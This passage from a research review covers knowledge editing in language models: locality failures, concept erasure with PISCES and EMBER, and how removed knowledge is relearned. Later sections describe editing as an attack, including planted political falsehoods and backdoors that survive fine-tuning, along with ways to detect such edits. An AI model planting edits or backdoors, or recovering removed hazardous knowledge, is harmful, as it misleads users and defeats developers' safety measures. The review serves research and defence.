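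An unedited model can use a new fact quite naturally if the fact is in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, Learn the Inference (LTI), pushes the edited model's internal states and output towards those the unedited model produces with such a prompt. On GPT-J, ROME with LTI scores 49.7% on their version of the prepended test and 28.4% on questions about the edited subject. These results are close to SADR's, and LTI reduces performance on paraphrases by a similar amount. The two constraints are fairly different but seem to work about equally well, though the datasets differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

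Lowering the learning rate may work as well and is much simpler. Ye and colleagues point out that most of these methods inherited a rate of 0.5 for the value search, which pushes the vector to a size the model never normally produces. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain MEMIT with a rate of 0.01 did better than MEMIT with LTI on every measure they compared.

This seems to conflict with the attention account. Wang and colleagues had checked whether the size of the edited vector predicts failure, and found a correlation of 0.01 on the DNS prompts and 0.31 on the Relation prompts. They had also tried lower learning rates and found a worse trade-off than with SADR. But they went no lower than 0.05, and a correlation across edits that all use the same high rate would miss a problem that all of them share. An oversized vector could also cause the excess attention, in which case both accounts are right. Comparing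 SADR with plain ROME at a learning rate of 0.01, on the same prompts, would help to settle the question.

The results above concern locate-then-edit methods like ROME, but the failure also occurs with other methods. Wang and colleagues also tested MEND and WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate side memory. On GPT-J, MEND had a DNS of 5.4% and WISE had 5.9%, both lower than ROME's. Penalising attention drift raised these scores only to 7.4% for MEND and 12.7% for WISE.

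### Comparing the model with itself

The 2023 paper also criticized the usual scores for comparing only two answers and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, make a similar criticism and add evidence on why those scores mislead. They put 2,000 CounterFact neighborhood questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B, and its answer matched the dataset's in only 51% of cases. On the other 49%, the model still passed the usual comparison 81.2% of the time, because it gave the dataset's answer a higher probability than the answer an edit would introduce. A large part of the score therefore comes from facts the model didn't have before any edit.

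They propose dropping the listed answers and comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. One measure, which they do not claim is new, is the KL divergence, in the same direction as NKL. The other is top-k overlap, which compares the k most probable next tokens before the edit with the k most probable after it and reports the share that appear in both lists.

To see which measures respond to real damage, Liu and colleagues varied the constant in MEMIT that sets how much weight the old facts get. A lower constant means less protection. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch at each setting:

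| Weight on old facts | Neighborhood Score | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

Weakening the protection ten-thousandfold lowers the usual score by only 2.6 points, while the KL divergence rises 37-fold and the model's first choice of next token changes on about a quarter of the prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same change lowers the usual score from 85.5% to 68.5%. The usual score therefore reflects the change clearly on some models but barely on others.

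AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, drops MEMIT's protective term and instead restricts the weight change to directions that the existing keys hardly use, which in theory leaves old facts untouched. On Llama 3 it scores 87.2% on neighborhood prompts, about level with MEMIT's 87.7%, but its KL divergence is 0.63 against MEMIT's 0.43, so it disturbs unrelated predictions more. On zsRE, the older question-answering benchmark, AlphaEdit scores better than MEMIT on the usual measure but again does worse on KL divergence. These results fit the point in *BetaEdit* that no direction avoids all the stored keys. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that normal results on standard locality tests don't guarantee that a model edited with AlphaEdit weighs outside documents sensibly on facts nobody edited.

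The new measures have weaknesses too. Top-k overlap doesn't account for how probable each token is, so it stays the same when a token rises from 30% to 90% while remaining in first place. Neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Both also give high scores to editors that do very little, as CounterFact+ did with FT-L. For example, WISE has the best top-1 overlap in the Llama 3 comparison, at 97.7%, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded.

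Liu and colleagues, who don't cite the 2023 paper, compare whole distributions but never put the edited statement in the prompt. Wang and colleagues do put it in the prompt, but mostly compare two answers. Later work has therefore followed up the paper's two ideas separately, and developers of new methods haven't settled on either. *MetaKE* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still define specificity on CounterFact by comparing two answers on plain prompts. *KLOD* (2026) does apply the distributional idea, but during editing, by training the model to keep its other next-token predictions close to the original ones.

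### When earlier text undoes the edit

Context can also cause the opposite failure, making the edited fact disappear. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built the CHED benchmark to test for this in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. CHED takes edits from CounterFact and adds a short, natural sentence before each test prompt. The sentence contains a word that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player, one such sentence is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit counts as successful only if the model's continuation contains the new answer and not the old one.

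After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 90.9% when no sentence preceded the prompt. It fell to 72.7% after a sentence containing a word linked to the old answer, and to 46.4% after a sentence that named the old answer. The 46.4% figure probably overstates the damage, since a model that has just read an old answer such as "basketball" is more likely to repeat it for reasons unrelated to the edit. The drop to 72.7% is harder to explain this way because those sentences did not name the old answer. In a separate comparison, random sentences did much less harm than linked ones, and the linked sentences did more harm when they came from the user in a chat than when they were plain text before the prompt.

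Park and colleagues also propose an editing method, CoRE, which runs the value search with a range of distracting texts in front of the prompt and penalises differences between the resulting internal states. CoRE raises the three success rates to 92.4%, 83.1% and 55.4%. Their specificity score barely changes, at 34.8% against MEMIT's 34.7%. They measured that score only on CounterFact's plain neighborhood prompts, so it is unknown whether edits that hold up better against distracting text also intrude more on other subjects. This seems a real risk, because both effects depend on how strongly the model attends to the edited subject relative to the rest of the prompt.

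## What edit failures mean for using edits to make models safer

Changing a few weights to correct a dangerous falsehood about a medicine, or to remove detailed knowledge about making a weapon, takes far less compute than training a new model. Editing could also change the stored knowledge itself. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, a case study on toxic language, notes that even heavily aligned models can return to undesirable behaviour when given an unusual or adversarial prompt, which suggests that ordinary safety training may change mostly surface behaviour.

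A safety edit has to change its target, leave the rest of the model alone, and last when someone trains the model further or tries to recover the old knowledge. Current methods usually change the target, at least by the standard scores. The 2023 paper is about side effects on the rest of the model, and Barez's later experiments mostly test whether removal lasts.

### From harmless facts to safety edits

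Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited harmless facts, such as an actress's mother tongue. They didn't test safety edits, so applying their result to safety is an inference. ROME uses the same formula whatever a fact is about, so a correction about a drug should spread in the same way as a false claim about the Louvre. The spread is worst when the text mentions the edited subject, as it would in the conversations a safety edit is meant for. If a developer corrects the maximum dose of one painkiller, a user who asks about that painkiller and then about another has written something close to a CounterFact+ prompt, and might get the same dose for both. Tests that never mention the first drug wouldn't reveal the problem.

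The argument has two weak points. First, CounterFact edits are false, so they have to override what the model learned, and a true correction may need a smaller change to the model. Wang and colleagues did find much less leakage into other subjects with a set of question-and-answer edits and recent facts. Second, a developer who wants to remove knowledge often wants the model to refuse to answer, and CounterFact+ doesn't test whether a refusal spreads to neighbouring questions.

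Other studies measured safety directly. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that even a few dozen edits made models less safe under most methods, based on tests of toxic language and truthfulness. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two studies of deliberately harmful edits. Chen and colleagues wrote a single gender-biased sentence into Llama 3, and the model became more biased in most other categories too. Hazra and colleagues used ROME to write in an unethical answer, and the model gave more unethical answers on unrelated topics. These results show that a small edit can affect safety well outside its subject, although the edits aren't loud facts in the 2023 sense.

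### How firmly edits hold

Holmov and colleagues trained masks for ROME edits and also a MEMIT mask for each of three models. The MEMIT masks zeroed between 4.5% and 8.8% of the weights in one edited layer, which made the models prefer the original fact again in 70% to 78% of edits not used in training. So someone who downloads a model and knows which method and layer the developer used could probably train a mask on their own edits and use it to recover what the developer had overwritten.

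Deleting the neurons that represent a concept is more drastic. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether a concept removed this way stays away. They took three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and trained them to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Then they ranked every neuron by its saliency for location names, meaning how strongly it responds to them compared with the model's other neurons. With two labels, location and other, the ranking uses

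$$r_i = \big|\,q_i(\text{location}) - q_i(\text{other})\,\big|$$

where $q_i$ is neuron $i$'s average activation on words with that label. The hundred highest-ranked neurons get a saliency of 1, and the score falls with each further hundred. Lo and colleagues set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the labelling task. The table gives F1, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of names found, and is 1 for a perfect labeller. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

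| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, most salient half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, most salient half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The concept came back distributed differently across the layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the highly salient neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the peak moved from the last layer to the one before it, and in GPT-2 the concept ended up spread fairly evenly. Neurons that came to represent location names had often responded to related words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose. For example, the words that most strongly activated one DistilBERT neuron included "Bronze" and "Egyptian" at first,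 and "Damascus" and "Palestinian" after two epochs.

DistilBERT recovers quickly, but this is weaker evidence about safety edits than it appears. The F1 score covers every type of name, so a fall to 0.034 means the model had also stopped recognising people and organisations. The retraining data also included labelled locations, so the model relearned the concept from examples, which is easier than recovering it by training on something unrelated.

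DistilGPT2 initially lost little from the pruning, and removing random neurons hurt it more, which suggests that the saliency ranking didn't find the neurons this model relied on. The model also ended above its starting score, so it probably hadn't finished learning the task before the pruning.

All three models are tiny by current standards. Lo and colleagues describe GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but their results list only 12 layers above the embeddings, which matches the 124-million-parameter version. The experiment still shows that zeroing half of a small model's neurons doesn't stop it from relearning a concept. Lo and colleagues suggest that developers may have to repeat their edits during later training.

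### PISCES: removing part of a neuron's output

Removing whole neurons is imprecise because one neuron often serves several unrelated concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), which Barez co-wrote, proposed a more precise method called PISCES. It aims at concept erasure, altering the weights so that the model no longer has or uses knowledge of a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium.

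In the notation used for ROME, an MLP's output $Wk$ is the sum of the columns $w_i$ of $W$, each multiplied by one entry of $k$. PISCES edits these columns with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning. The method has three steps:

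1. Choose the features. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more or less likely. PISCES keeps features whose words are mostly about the concept, and a person checks the selection.
2. Choose the columns. The autoencoder gives each column $w_i$ an activation $m_f^i$ on each chosen feature $f$. If $\hat m_f$ is the highest activation of any column, PISCES selects the columns with $m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f$, where the threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. It leaves the others alone because every rewritten column adds a small error.
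3. Rewrite the columns. In each selected column, PISCES replaces $m_f^i$ with $-\mu\,\hat m_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit, and converts the result back into a column of weights. With a positive $\mu$, the column pushes the output away from the concept.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To test for relearning, they trained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after removing any passage that answered a test question. If the model can then answer the questions, the answers must still have been in its weights in some form. This is a much better test than retraining on the original task. The table compares PISCES with MEMIT and RMU, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of the concept into noise. Every figure is a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

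| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform similarly on erasure and specificity, within the margins of error, and differ mainly in relearning. Even with PISCES, Llama's accuracy on the erased concept rises from 8% to 65% of its original level after training on text that doesn't contain the answers. On Gemma, MEMIT resists relearning as well as PISCES does, but it also destroys most of the model's knowledge of similar topics, so its low relearning score may partly reflect general damage.

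The method also depends on the autoencoder having a clean feature for the concept. It worked well on golf and baseball but less well on uranium, which is closer to what a safety team would want to remove.

### The 2026 retest

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, retested PISCES, which Suslik and Geva had both worked on, on eight of the concepts. This time they asked each question once as an open question and once with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The figures are plain accuracies, in percent.

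| Edit | Gemma, open | Gemma, four options | Llama, open | Llama, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 86.2 |
| PISCES | 6.5 | 60.5 | 5.3 | 51.5 |
| PISCES with embedding edits | 5.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 | 33.5 |

After PISCES, the models rarely produce the right answer but still recognise it much of the time. Much of the knowledge therefore remains, which the open questions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used couldn't show. The table uses the settings that worked best on the four-option questions. With settings chosen for open questions, Llama's four-option accuracy was 76.0%, not far below the unedited model's.

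Suslik and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they first enter the model, which PISCES doesn't edit. Their addition, EMBER, finds directions shared by the embeddings of tokens related to a concept and subtracts them from those embeddings. It can be quite precise. In one example, Gemma no longer recognised Harry Potter but could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

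The edits still lack specificity. On open-ended questions about similar topics, Gemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 42.0% with PISCES alone and to 51.0% with EMBER added. The original tests had shown a much smaller loss.

Combining EMBER with a different MLP edit gave the most durable result. On Llama, across 18 concepts, four-option accuracy after relearning was 35%, compared with 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP, another recent method. This is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing to count as real progress. But EMBER edited only English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect the concept to remain accessible in other languages.

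### Barez's view of what removal can do

Machine unlearning is the wider field of making a model forget particular data or knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues argue that unlearning is promising for deleting data, such as personal records covered by privacy law, but limited as a way to control what a model can do. Barez led the 19-author paper and wrote most of it.

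Unlearning may fail to remove a capability, mainly because capabilities, unlike facts, come from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has lost a particular software exploit might work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge. Removing knowledge of security flaws can also weaken a model's defences, because the model may then fail to recognise and avoid them. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one part of a larger set of safety measures.

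The relearning results, including the later ones for PISCES, support the more modest part of this view, that current methods don't remove knowledge reliably. The claim about rebuilding capabilities rests more on argument and hypothetical examples. The erasure tests above can't settle that claim because they cover facts like Harry Potter's middle name, which a model can't work out by reasoning. A proper test would remove the key facts behind a skill and then check whether a capable model can still complete the task.

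### Editing more than facts

Michael Ripa reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023), a post that cites the 2023 paper and received feedback from Hoelscher-Obermaier and Kran. Ripa imagines a developer who overwrites everything a chatbot knows about where poisonous mushrooms grow. The developer would have to edit an enormous number of facts, and one missed association could leak the information. A user could also restore the knowledge for one conversation by pasting in a document about mushrooms. And removing facts wouldn't remove a goal of harming people, so a model with that goal could still promote the benefits of foraging and dismiss the risks.

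Ripa still thinks editing could help with alignment if researchers aimed it at goals, actions and decisions. They would search for edits that produce a desired change in behaviour instead of listing facts by hand. Sam Marks gives a small example in *turning off lights with model editing* (2023). David Bau, an interpretability researcher, wanted an image generator to draw bedrooms with the lamps switched off, but careful prompting didn't work. In another image model, researchers found a neuron that controlled the brightness of the lamps and turned it down.

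The example shows that changing a model's internals can succeed where instructions fail, but it is very different from editing a goal. The researchers changed an activation while the model ran, not its weights, and the result was easy to check because anyone can see whether a lamp is on. Editing a goal would presumably affect far more of the model's behaviour than editing one fact, so side effects would be harder to test for, and CounterFact+ offers no obvious way to test for them.

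### Edits as attacks, and how to detect them

Youssef and colleagues argue that editing is itself a safety risk. The tools are free and easy to use, most methods need only one example per fact, and MEMIT can write ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter model in under three minutes. An attacker could publish a model that is better at summarising news but also contains a few added political falsehoods. Sites that host models don't check how uploaders have changed the models. Youssef and colleagues accept that some edits break a model, but say later versions of the methods have fixed much of this.

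They also call edits stealthy, partly because edits score high on specificity. The 2023 results weaken this point, since those scores generally come from prompts that don't mention the edited subject. A loud fact could expose an attacker, but a user who doesn't know which subject the attacker chose has little reason to try a prompt that would reveal the edit.

Detecting a planted edit is a different problem from detecting that an edit failed. CounterFact+ is for a developer who knows what the edit was and wants to know what else it changed. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and other researchers considered a user who wants to know whether a model's answer comes from its original training or from a later edit. They made 1,000 edits with each of four methods and discarded the unsuccessful ones, so they never applied their detector to failed edits. For ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact,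 837 edits remained.

The detector is a simple classifier that uses the model's final internal state and its 1,000 most probable next tokens. ROME and MEMIT edits stand out because they make the model unusually confident. Holmov and colleagues measured the same effect in GPT-2 XL, where the average probability was 0.045 for original facts before editing and 0.87 for new facts after ROME. Methods that train a second network to make the edit leave subtler traces. The detector also needs a list of facts to check, and its two labels don't fit loud facts well. If a model says that Obama was born in Rome because it was edited to place the Louvre there, the edit caused the error even though nobody edited Obama's birthplace.

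Edits that plant backdoors may last longer than safety edits. Youssef and colleagues cite work in which Li and colleagues used editing to install backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the attacker's preferred output. These backdoors survived fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the relearning results, because ordinary fine-tuning does little to remove a trigger that never appears in the training data, whereas the relearning tests train the model on the topic the developer removed.

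A defender might be able to use the same kind of mask against planted facts, but the mask also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama 3.2's perplexity, which measures this (higher is worse), rose from 9.5 to 10.8 after 1,000 MEMIT edits, and to 12.5 after Holmov and colleagues applied the mask.
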